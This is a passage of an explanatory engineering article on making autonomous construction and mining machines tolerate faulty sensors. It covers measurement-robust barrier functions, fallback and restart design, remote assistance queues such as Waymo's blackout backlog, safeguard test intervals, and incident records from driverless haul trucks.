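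These tests introduced deliberate faults only in the controller. The architecture offers much less protection against faulty sensors. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes both controllers as receiving the same sensor data. If the monitor uses that data too, a false position reading can make a dangerous state look recoverable. At Taum Sauk, a monitor that relied on the level sensors in the loose pipe would have calculated that the water was more than 3 feet below the lowest part of the wall and left the pump running.

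The monitor can have a sensor of its own, or it can allow for a certain amount of error in the shared one.

### A margin for measurement error

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. For the dumper, if x is the distance from the trench in metres,

h(x) = x − 2

The software limits how fast h may fall, commonly to α times its current value, where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, the dumper may approach the trench at up to x − 2 metres per second, which is 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres and zero at 2 metres. A safety filter enforces this limit by changing the planner's command as little as possible.

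The software knows only the measured distance x̂, however. Suppose that the measurement is wrong by at most e, and that h changes by at most L for each unit of change in x. Then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L·|x − x̂| ≥ h(x̂) − L·e

If the machine keeps h(x̂) at or above L·e, the true h(x) cannot be negative. For the dumper, L is 1, so with a possible error of 0.5 metres it has to keep x̂ − 2 ≥ 0.5, or a measured distance of at least 2.5 metres. Its true distance is then at least 2 metres.

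The error e has to cover the errors in everything used to calculate the distance, including the mapped position of the edge. If the dumper's position can be off by 0.3 metres and the mapped edge by 0.2 metres, e is 0.5 metres. If the edge crumbles after the survey, e has to be larger.

Suppose someone enters the wrong coordinates for the satellite base station, so every measured distance is 1.5 metres too large. The dumper stops at a measured 2.5 metres, as the rule requires, but it is only 1 metre from the edge. The true value of h is −1, but the software calculates 0.5 and raises no alarm. To cover this error, the rule would have to require a measured distance of 3.5 metres at all times, including the many days when the base station is set up correctly.

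The margin doesn't have to cover the 1.5-metre offset if it is combined with fault detection. If a lidar on the dumper also measures the distance to the edge, with an error of at most 0.1 metres, the software can stop the dumper whenever the lidar and satellite distances differ by more than 0.4 metres. As long as the lidar is working properly, the 1.5-metre offset will then trigger a stop, and the margin only has to cover satellite errors of up to 0.5 metres.

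*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposes barrier functions that allow for measurement error by requiring a command to be safe for every state that fits the measurement. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that this requirement reduces to the ordinary barrier function condition when the error is zero.

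Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, tested a filter that allows for errors in a robot's estimated position. They used a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. They shifted its estimated position sideways by 15 centimetres, and the robot also underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent. The robot collided in three of ten runs with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the filter that allowed for the errors.

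On its own, this is weak evidence, because even if the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten. The simulations are more convincing. In 1,000 simulated quadcopter flights per filter, at the larger of two reported error settings, the ordinary filter allowed collisions or other safety violations in 17.7 percent of flights and the new one allowed none.

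For the walking robot, Rober and colleagues set the error bound to cover both the shift and the drift, which they had measured in earlier test runs. The trial did not include an error larger than the bound, like the dumper's 1.5-metre offset. Their filter uses a neural network to calculate the margin and has no formal guarantee, although they describe a slower version that can calculate a command and then check whether the guarantee holds.

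A large margin can rule out every position. If the dumper has to drive between two trenches 5 metres apart, a margin of 0.5 metres leaves only the exact midline, and a margin of 0.6 metres leaves no permitted position. Rober and colleagues observed a related problem in simulation with filters that look for one command that is safe wherever the robot might be. When an obstacle was straight ahead and the robot could have been slightly to either side of it, some runs ended without the robot settling on a direction. Overly strong settings can also make a machine jerky, according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), because tiny changes in the estimate then cause large changes in the command.

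### The EARTH excavator

EARTH is a project at the University at Buffalo to automate a Takeuchi TB-235 excavator, and it includes a safety layer based on a barrier function. Turkar, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Excavation Autonomy with Resilient Traversability and Handling*, describe the layer for a simplified arm with three joints that moves in a flat plane. At each moment, the software chooses the joint speeds θ̇ that

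minimise ½‖θ̇‖² + pδ², subject to V̇ ≤ −γV + δ and ḣ ≥ −αh

V is the squared distance from the tip of the arm to its target, so the first condition makes the tip approach the target. The second keeps the tip away from an obstacle. The slack δ lets the arm give up some progress when the two conditions conflict, with a penalty set by p. In the first simulations p was zero. Taken literally, that would make standing still optimal, so those simulations presumably ran without the slack.

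In simulation, the tip moved around an obstacle, but the rest of the arm could still have hit it. The team therefore added a version that treats each link as an ellipse. With this version, the whole arm avoided a small obstacle. *Projects*, a web page by team member Sugheerth Sreedharan, also lists a two-joint arm that moves in three dimensions among several obstacles.

Turkar and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their simulation does not yet include limits on the arm's joint angles, speeds or actuators, and they warn that adding those limits could leave no command that satisfies all the conditions. The DRONES Lab, which runs the three-year project with funding from the company Moog, listed no later results for the safety layer on its project page in June 2026.

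The tests also did not include sensor errors, which are a problem on this machine. Its tilt sensors drift, and its hydraulic pressure readings are ambiguous, because high pressure can come from moving an empty bucket fast or a full one slowly. On a 5-metre arm, an error of 2 degrees at the lowest joint moves the tip by about 17 centimetres.

Adding an error margin would take some care, because EARTH's h is the squared distance from the obstacle minus the squared clearance. If the clearance is 1 metre and the error at most 0.1 metres, the tip must keep a measured distance of at least 1.1 metres, so h must be at least 1.1² − 1² = 0.21. Near the obstacle, L is about 2.2. An engineer who assumed it was 1, as for the dumper, would use a margin of only 0.1, and the tip could come 5 centimetres too close.

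### The cost of tight limits

Tight limits reduce output, and people under pressure to produce may loosen them. A dumper that brakes 5 metres from every trench makes fewer trips than one that brakes at 4.1 metres, and a robot that needs approval for each refill is idle while it waits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a robot that refuses too often can be safe but of little use. The contractor at Taum Sauk delayed the backup probes' response by a minute to avoid needless stops.

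The usual reply is to set each limit according to the harm that breaking it would cause. Taking unreserved mortar from the store does little harm, so the robot can do it without approval, up to the refill cap. Taking mortar reserved for the stairwell would delay another crew, so it should need approval. If the robot pumps 2,400 kg a day and refills every 120 kg, requiring approval for each refill would mean 20 requests a day, nearly all of them routine. A supervisor would probably start approving them without checking. If the robot needs approval only to exceed the cap or use reserved stock, requests should be rare, and each one is a good reason to inspect the level sensor.

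Safety limits also need not reduce performance much. In the quadcopter simulations, the error-aware filter increased the average flight time from 4.50 to 4.56 seconds. Jäger and colleagues made the monitor less restrictive by having it account for the curve of the path ahead and choose between two backup controllers, a slow one that can recover from more situations and a faster one. In simulation, the complex controller could stray 0.44 metres from the path on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 metres with a single backup.

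When a site sets limits by the severity of the accidents they prevent, the limits against the worst accidents are the tightest. Serious faults are rare, so nearly every stop these limits cause will seem unnecessary, and the site will still face pressure to loosen them. It can make them harder to change by storing them where the planner cannot alter them and requiring every change to have a named approver and an expiry date.

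Giving crews a legitimate way to gain room also helps. If a crew needs the dumper closer to the trench, reducing the possible error from 0.5 to 0.1 metres through better measurement would cut the required distance from 2.5 to 2.1 metres, and the true clearance would still be at least 2 metres. The crew would have to show that the new error figure holds on that site, including after someone moves the base station.

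## Stopping, working on at reduced capability, and restarting

Limits on a machine's actions reduce the harm from an undetected false reading. Once the software flags a reading as unreliable, the machine needs a fallback, which is what it does when it can no longer rely on its input or plan. Stopping is the best-known fallback, but it is not always the right one.

| Fallback | When it is right | What can go wrong |
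|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | The machine is stable at rest and in nobody's way | A load is hanging, or other trucks are coming |
| Work more slowly or without some functions | The remaining sensors are enough for the remaining work | The software still uses the doubtful reading for something else |
| Use a calculated value instead | The calculation does not depend on the doubtful sensor | The calculation's error grows with time or distance |
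| Drive to a safe place | Position, steering and brakes are sound | The doubtful reading is the position |
| Ask a person | There is time, and the person can see something the software can't | The radio link is down, or many machines ask at once |

When a sensor falsely indicates a shortage, most of the machine often remains usable. If the mortar robot's level sensor reads empty but its dispensing log implies 380 kg, the software can prevent refills and orders while letting the robot continue laying blocks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving such a reduced mode its own explicit limits. The mortar robot has one such limit, a compulsory check once the log reaches 400 kg.

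A machine should also limit how long it relies on a calculated value. Suppose a dumper loses satellite reception and calculates its position from how far its wheels have turned, with an error of up to 2 percent of the distance driven. If it has a margin of 0.5 metres for position errors, it can drive 25 metres before the error could exceed that margin. In mud, where the wheels slip and the error might be 10 percent, it can drive only 5 metres. Five metres may be enough to back away from a trench but not to finish the trip.

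Moving a faulty machine to a better place can be risky. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, studied what should happen after a self-driving car stops itself because of a fault. If a remote operator tries to move it to the hard shoulder, the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, or the movement may confuse drivers who expected it to stay put. A haul truck driving to a parking bay with a fault could have all of these problems.

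### When standing still is dangerous

A machine's minimal risk condition is the state in which it presents the least danger after a fault. For a wheeled machine on level ground this is usually a standstill, but an excavator holding a pipe over a trench has to put the pipe down first. A truck that stops on a steep ramp may roll or slide if its parking brake or the ground doesn't hold, and the next truck may come round the bend before receiving a warning. Concrete stiffens in an idle pump's hose, so the pump has to keep it moving or clear the hose. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that a machine in situations like these first secure its load, reduce stored energy or reach a stable configuration.

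Road traffic provides examples of harmful stops. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports about self-driving vehicles. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In Austin, several cars that pulled over because of severe weather partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Also in Austin, a stopped car obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. The collection cannot show how often stopping does harm, because it doesn't count the stops that went well.

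The least dangerous state a machine can reach may still be too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin point out that an operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest not letting automated cars drive where an emergency stop would force this choice. A mine could follow this advice by building stopping bays along a ramp before sending driverless trucks up it.

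### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines three ways of handling a fault without unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and goes into a well-defined condition. A fail-degraded system keeps working with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system keeps working with full performance.

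One example is a steering system that needs 10 units of torque and has two electric motors, one of which goes limp after a fault. If each motor can supply 10 units, the system keeps its full capability and is fail-operational. If each can supply only 6, the system works at reduced capability and is fail-degraded, provided that 6 is enough to steer safely. The faulty motor itself is fail-safe in both cases. A claim that a machine is "fail-operational" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the part and the faults it covers.

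The number of level gauges a machine needs depends on whether it stops or keeps filling when one gives a false reading. Two independent gauges are enough if the machine stops when they disagree. To keep filling, it needs a third gauge or a level calculated from separate measurements, such as the flow through the pump.

Fail-safe design is cheaper, and engineers have less to verify because they only have to show that the machine reaches one safe condition. It suits most earthmoving, where a delay usually does little harm. Fail-operational design is worth more where a stop is dangerous or expensive. Suppose a third gauge costs $6,000 a year with maintenance and prevents four stops a year. On an excavator that loses $800 per stop, the gauge saves $3,200 a year, which is less than it costs. On a concrete pump, if each stop ruins a hose and a delivery worth $5,000 together, it saves $20,000 a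 year.

The extra hardware also develops faults and needs repair, and copies of the same design can fail together. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear power, where adding more units has not been enough to make vital safety systems extremely reliable. They recommend using different designs instead, such as emergency generators with different diesel engines. They think it is technically feasible to build cars that recover without outside help, but expect higher costs and some remaining uncertainty.

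Once one of a machine's three gauges fails, the machine can still detect a second fault but can no longer keep working when one occurs. It therefore needs a deadline for repair, after which it stops even if the two remaining gauges agree.

### The time budget

A fallback has to start early enough to work. If a machine travels at speed v, takes time t to detect a fault and brakes at a, it comes to rest after

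d = v·t + v² / (2a)

A truck moving at 10 metres per second that takes 0.5 seconds to detect a fault and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 30 metres to stop, 5 during detection and 25 during braking. Each further second of detection adds 10 metres. If detection took 13 seconds, as it did for the frozen velocity reading on Dhyani and colleagues' simulated ferry, the truck would need 155 metres. On a 10 percent downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half the braking, which increases the stopping distance with 0.5-second detection from 30 metres to about 54.

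Slowing down gives the truck much more time to detect a fault. At 5 metres per second, it needs only 6.25 metres to brake. With 30 metres available, that leaves 4.75 seconds for detection instead of 0.5. This is a good reason to slow down at the first suspicion and use the extra time to find out whether the reading is false.

The budget also determines who or what can make the decision. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) cites an average human reaction time of about half a second to unexpected robot behaviour, while a robot can hit something in about a fifth of a second. It also cites 15.38 seconds for GPT-4 to produce a robot plan and 2.87 seconds for a small specialised language model. The truck would travel 154 metres and 29 metres in those times. Newer models may be faster, but braking does not need to depend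 on one, because a simple program can stop the truck and the language model can then plan what to do next.

For a filling process, the time available to act is the free space divided by the filling rate. If the mortar hopper has room for 120 kg and mortar arrives at 2 kg per second, the robot has one minute. The supervisors at Buncefield had about two and a half hours, but no alarm alerted them.

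### A fallback as a state machine

Engineers often write a fallback as a state machine, which is a list of operating states with rules for moving between them. The one below is for a dumper that measures its distance from a trench by both satellite and lidar. The numbers are illustrative.

| State | What the dumper does | When it enters the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drives at up to 2 m/s | From Slow, once the two distances have stayed within 0.2 m of each other for 30 seconds, or from Stopped, when a person releases it |
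| Slow | Drives at up to 1 m/s and goes no closer to the trench | From Normal, as soon as the distances differ by more than 0.3 m |
| Stopped | Brakes and stays where it is | From Normal or Slow, as soon as the distances differ by more than 0.4 m, a reading is missing for half a second, or the dumper would enter Slow for the third time in an hour |

Suppose the difference varies between 0.28 and 0.32 metres. With a single threshold of 0.3 and no delay, the dumper would keep speeding up and slowing down. With these rules, it slows down once and stays slow until the readings have agreed closely for 30 seconds. The delay applies only to the return to Normal, because a delay before entering Slow or Stopped would use up stopping distance.

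The Stopped state latches, so the dumper stays stopped even if the readings agree again. This matters because a faulty sensor can work again for a while before anyone finds the cause, as the gauge at Buncefield repeatedly did. The limit on repeated entries into Slow serves the same purpose for faults that come and go.

Opinions differ on whether every stop needs a latch. Stolte and colleagues cite authors who require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until something outside it, such as a reset, releases it. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1:2024 always requires human interaction before an automated vehicle resumes driving after such a stop, while EU rules can allow the vehicle to resume after checking for itself that the cause has gone. Latching every stop would take a lot of staff time. A latch is most useful when the cause is unknown or when people may have approached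 the machine.

Switching between operating states can itself be dangerous. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), a study of a driverless vehicle for roadworks, lists as hazards an unintended change to manual mode with no driver on board and an unintended emergency halt near moving traffic. Engineers therefore have to test the changes between states as well as the behaviour in each state.

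### Two trucks that drove off during recovery

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a restart that nearly injured two people at a mine in Western Australia. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless haul trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost communications and could not resume by themselves. They sent two operators to board the trucks and recover them manually, and gave instructions to deactivate vehicles in the area.

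In fact, both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communications, and the control system had projected a safety bubble that held the trucks in place. As the operators went to board, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. The bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

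The trucks were stopped in "exception" mode, which ended automatically when its cause disappeared, so they could restart while people were near them. They should have been suspended before anyone approached. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. The trucks did not detect that someone was about to board. WorkSafe WA also lists two other contributing causes: staff could override critical safety controls, and there was confusion about what the trucks do in each mode.

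The original cause had gone, so checking for it would not have prevented this. The stop had created a new hazard by bringing two people to the trucks. A restart check therefore has to cover anything that may have changed while the machine was stopped. One solution is to give each person who approaches a truck a key, and to keep the truck disabled until all the keys are returned.

Resuming the last command is also a bad rule after a false shortage. Suppose the mortar robot stops on its way to fetch 500 kg, and a technician frees the stuck level sensor. If the robot then resumes its last command, it will still fetch mortar it doesn't need, although every sensor now works. A safer restart has these steps:

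1. A person finds the cause, or confirms the level by a method that does not use the suspect sensor.
2. The software discards the old state estimate and plan, and cancels any orders that depended on the false reading.
3. The robot takes new readings and makes a new plan.
4. Someone confirms that nobody is in its way and releases the latch.
5. The robot works slowly for a set time, and stops again if the level does not fall as it pumps.

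The last step would catch a sensor that jams again, but not one that the technician reinstalled at the wrong height. That sensor's reading is off by a constant amount, so the reading still falls as the robot pumps. To catch this fault, someone has to compare the reading with a level measured another way.

### What a remote operator needs to see

A remote operator can confirm a reading only with information that does not depend on it. Kröger and Brettin note that a stranded car's own system is the main source of data about the car, so an operator may be looking at the same false values that caused the stop. The screen should show a camera view of the material and a second measurement of the level, each with its time. A graph of earlier readings also helps. At Taum Sauk, a graph of the level alongside the pumps' running times would have made the stalled reading on the last night easy to spot.

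The operator also needs to know what the machine was trying to do, what it can still do, and how much time is left. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists all three among the things a handover should communicate. If the operator can't decide what to do from the picture, someone has to go to the site. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) gives this job to a field operator, who drives or removes the vehicle when remote support fails.

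Human advice can be wrong as well. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving vehicle companies, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car. The car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies had claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A mortar robot should likewise enforce its refill cap even when a supervisor approves a refill.

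The senator's office also found that average one-way delays between vehicle and operator ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. A 300-millisecond delay is negligible when judging a tank level, but a truck at 10 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. If the link fails, the machine must reach its minimal risk condition on its own. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that some sources assign this task to the driving software and others to a separate system. A separate system is better when the driving software's data are in doubt.

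### How many machines one person can serve

Watching machines takes less effort than solving their problems. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies for the US defence research agency DARPA in which one person could supervise 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a user study of remote help for cars at roadworks, found that satisfaction was higher with two simultaneous requests than with one, and concluded that people can handle several requests within limits. *FleetAgent* (2026) points out that each switch to another vehicle takes effort, because the operator has to work out afresh what is happening there.

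Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. Their workload is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their assistants intervene. If each car requested help once every two hours and each request took a minute, an assistant would have about 21 minutes of work an hour. If something made every car request help once every 20 minutes, the work would rise to 129 minutes an hour, and the queue would grow until the requests stopped.

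On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

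Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Response times lengthened from about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service about an hour later. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

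Stanford CIS observed that some stopped cars were also blocking others. The order in which they restarted therefore mattered, as it would for trucks on a single-lane mine ramp.

The power cut triggered hundreds of requests at once, which formed a queue. On a building site, a dust storm or a failed satellite base station could do the same. Staffing for the average number of requests is not enough in such cases. The machines also need a fallback that is safe for as long as the queue might last. A supervisor could answer all the requests at once, but a wrong answer would then go to every machine.

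### How nuisance trips weaken a fallback

Each needless protective stop gives staff a reason to distrust the next one. WorkSafe WA says earlier communication problems may have desensitised the operators in Western Australia to the hazard. At Taum Sauk, a contractor delayed the backup's response to prevent intermittent stops. Each account covers a single site and was written after something had gone wrong, and neither measures how many needless stops it takes before people change their behaviour.

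The pressure on staff to raise the disagreement threshold depends partly on how much working time is lost to each false alarm. Suppose the dumper's two distance measurements disagree ten times a day for harmless reasons. If each disagreement causes a latched stop and a 20-minute visit, the site loses more than three hours of work. If each one only halves the dumper's speed for a minute, the site loses the equivalent of five minutes. With the slowdown, staff have little reason to raise the threshold, and the latched stop can be kept for large or repeated disagreements.

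A fallback that causes little disruption is also easy to ignore, so the software should count how often the dumper slows down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for frequent small interventions, because they can be a sign of shrinking safety margins even when no single one is a failure. A rise from ten slowdowns a day to thirty might mean that a lidar bracket is working loose.

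Since the blackout, Waymo can mark an area as having a power cut, so that dark traffic lights there prompt fewer needless requests for confirmation from its cars. The outage information gives the cars more evidence to use, unlike raising a threshold, which makes alarms rarer by ignoring weaker evidence. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. However, the cars now depend on someone marking the right area and removing the mark when the power returns.

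## Testing, the accident record and legal requirements

Safeguards against faulty sensors are idle most of the time, so months of trouble-free operation are weak evidence that they work. To show that a machine tolerates sensor faults, its manufacturer has to work out which faults could occur, cause them deliberately, and make sure that someone keeps testing the safeguards once the machine is in use.

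### Listing the ways a machine can fail

Engineers usually begin with a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. They go through the machine part by part, write down each way a part could fail, work out what the machine would then do, and name the protection against it. A few lines for the mortar robot might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect without protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
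| Level sensor | Sticks at empty | The robot refills a full hopper | The refill cap |
| Stroke counter | Keeps the previous day's total | The cap allows too large a refill | A check that the total is zero when the shift starts |
| Radio link | Loses the store's confirmation | The robot sends the same order again | The cap on orders |
| Scale that weighs refills | Reads 20 percent low | The cap leaves room for mortar that won't fit | None |

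The line for the scale is the most useful because it reveals a gap. If the scale reads 20 percent low, the software counts a 120 kg refill as 96 kg and lets the robot fetch another 24 kg even though the hopper is already full. A float switch near the rim would close this gap.

An FMEA normally considers one fault at a time, and it includes only the faults that the engineers thought of. The protections it lists may also not work. An analyst at Taum Sauk could have listed the backup probes as protection against water-level readings that were too low, but only a survey of the wall would have shown that the probes were too high.

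### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection can check the predictions in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A small program between the sensor and the controller alters the readings, for example by adding an offset, repeating the last value or delaying each message. Testers vary the size of the fault and when it begins, then record how long the machine takes to detect it and what the machine does in the meantime. When the altered readings falsely indicate a shortage, the most important result is how much the machine takes after it already has enough.

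The number of runs grows quickly. Suppose a machine has 12 sensors, and testers want to try seven types of fault at five sizes and ten moments in the job. That makes

12 × 7 × 5 × 10 = 4,200 runs

Testing faulty sensors one at a time, at five minutes a run, would take about 15 days on a real machine. Testing every pair in the same way would take more than 800,000 runs, or nearly eight years. Testers therefore do most of this work in simulation, where they can do many runs at once.

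A simulator includes only the faults and surroundings that somebody programmed, as ispace learned from its first attempt to land on the Moon. Testers should therefore repeat some of the simulated runs on the real machine. They can pull out a connector, tie up a float, cover half of a lidar or loosen a bracket. Loosening a bracket is especially useful because it moves every sensor bolted to it, while a simulated offset may affect only one.

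If a machine completes n independent test runs without overfilling anything, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 runs, this limit is about 1 percent, and it holds only for faults like those tested.

Testers also need runs without any fault, to count false alarms. *Haul truck safety research* (Bickson, 2022) lists test methods for false detections, standard tests and simulations among the research gaps for haul truck collision warning systems. Without such tests, a mine may learn a system's false-alarm rate only from its drivers, who may by then have stopped trusting the alarm.

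### How often to test a safeguard

A high-level switch can break without anyone noticing, because nothing triggers it in normal work. Let λ be the rate of such hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average the switch stays broken for half the interval. The share of time for which it is unavailable is therefore about

λT / 2

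With 2 hidden failures per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), this comes to 0.0088, or about 0.9 percent.

Suppose a second, independent switch can also stop the filling. The safeguard now fails only when both are broken. At time t after the last test, each is broken with a probability of about λt, so the probability that both are is (λt)². Averaged over the interval, this gives

(λT)² / 3 = 0.0001

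or 0.01 percent, which is 86 times better than one switch.

If 10 percent of the failures affect both switches, for instance because one technician mounts both too high, these common-cause failures make the pair unavailable for a fraction 0.1 × λT/2 of the time, or 0.088 percent. Independent failures add another 0.008 percent, for a total of about 0.1 percent. The second switch therefore reduces unavailability by a factor of about 9, compared with 86 if all failures were independent.

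| Safeguard | Unavailable with yearly tests | Unavailable with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.88% | 0.073% |
| Two independent switches | 0.010% | 0.00007% |
| Two switches, 10% of failures shared | 0.096% | 0.0074% |
| Three switches, 10% of failures shared | 0.088% | 0.0073% |

A third switch hardly helps if shared failures disable all three. Frequent testing helps because it shortens the time a failure, shared or not, stays hidden. One switch tested monthly is available slightly more of the time than a pair tested yearly.

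These figures assume that every test finds every failure. If the yearly test finds only 70 percent of them and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, a single switch is unavailable about 3.2 percent of the time, nearly four times as much as with a perfect test. The test lever at Buncefield, for example, could not reveal a fault in the float mechanism. A test can also leave a safeguard disabled, as that lever could, so a good procedure ends with a check that the device is back in service.

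A backup's unavailability matters more the more often the main sensor fails. Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about 50 times a year. Suppose one in ten of these episodes would have led to an overflow without the high-level switch. The tank would then overflow about once in 23 years if the switch were unavailable 0.9 percent of the time, and more than twice a year if someone left it disabled half the time.

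In layers of protection analysis, the analyst estimates how often an initial fault occurs and multiplies that by each safeguard's probability of failure. This calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. After the Buncefield accident, a task group of industry representatives and regulators recommended the method for fuel depots. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examines how operators had applied the method and where they needed to improve.

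### The record from mines

Driverless trucks have worked in mines long enough to provide evidence from outside the test site. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,070 were in operation worldwide in 2022, including 706 in Australia.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), a Curtin University study, covers 998 haul-truck incidents at one Australian mine from the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was switching from manned to driverless trucks. Manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks had 866. If both were equally prone to incidents, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

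Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine in the same study as BHP's Jimblebar and report that its truck incident rate fell by more than 90 percent over the period. But replacing trucks that average 968 incidents with trucks that average 866 would reduce the rate by only about 11 percent. Most of the fall must therefore reflect changes over time, perhaps because staff got better at running the driverless fleet or reported incidents differently. The yearly rates are also hard to reconcile with the study's average of 921 for the whole period, since the highest yearly rate is 858.

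Reporting was uneven. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had filed many driverless incidents under financial rather than safety impacts, so the researchers' first search missed them. The benefit of driverless operation to drivers is clearer. A driver was hurt in 136 of the 566 manned incidents, while three of the 432 driverless incidents injured technicians.

The study has no category for faulty sensors. In 190 of the driverless incidents, a truck left its lane. Some trucks braked hard when the network failed, some slid on wet roads that they couldn't detect, and some stopped suddenly for an object. The software could not tell tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a truck might brake for tumbleweed even though its sensors were working properly.

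Sometimes people overruled sensors that were right. Trucks reversed over windrows, which are long banks of earth, because surveyors had not added them to the digital map. The trucks detected the windrows, but technicians saw nothing in the way on their screens and overrode the detection, so the trucks continued to their dumping points. The technicians rejected a correct reading because it disagreed with a faulty map, much as ispace's software had done.

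Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also reviewed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that Western Australia's regulator published for 2010 to 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle entered the truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Another ten involved a loss of traction. A sensor failure is more plausible in a separate 2018 case, in which an autonomous drill rig drove into a parked vehicle. The mine stopped its other autonomous machines and tested their hazard detection, but the published summary gives no cause.

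### Four collisions and the part sensors played

In August 2014, a driverless truck and a manned water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia. The control room had sent the truck around a turning loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. According to WorkSafe WA's report 226, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, the truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not avoid it. The cart driver had a screen showing the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. No sensor was at fault. The regulator blames poor control over changes to the road plan.

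A damaged sensor contributed to a collision in New South Wales, though it was not the main cause. On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine reversed into a manned 120-ton excavator. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the excavator's position system was out of use because of a damaged boom sensor, so neither the dozers nor their remote operator received its location. The earth bank that should have separated the machines was missing, and the excavator driver thought all the dozers had moved to the other end of the site.

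The position system would not have stopped the dozer even if it had been working. It gave an alarm only when a vehicle crossed the boundary of the work area, and the excavator stayed inside the boundary all shift. A working system might still have shown the excavator's position to the remote operator, who was looking at another dozer at the time. The dozer kept driving toward its programmed position and hit the excavator several times. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, once its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The excavator driver was unhurt.

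The mine then installed a system that compares the satellite positions of the excavator and the dozers and stops any dozer that comes within 20 metres of the excavator. Workers also carry a device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. The mine no longer needs earth banks inside the work area. Dropping them was understandable, because dozers had moved between slots so often that the banks were unreliable. However, the automatic stop depends on accurate positions for both machines, while an intact bank works even when a position is wrong.

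A driverless truck reversed into an excavator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland after a communications failure. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that the excavator operator had put the bucket on the ground and left the cab. Communication came back as the operator was returning, and the truck started to reverse. The collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder but hurt nobody.

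The state's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the collision a failure of safety systems and wanted the law to cover remote start-up. These views are compatible, because every component may have worked as designed while the restart procedure allowed a truck to move with a worker nearby. The inspectorate told mines to review how they start up after communications failures. The two trucks in Western Australia that drove off while workers were boarding them were a similar case.

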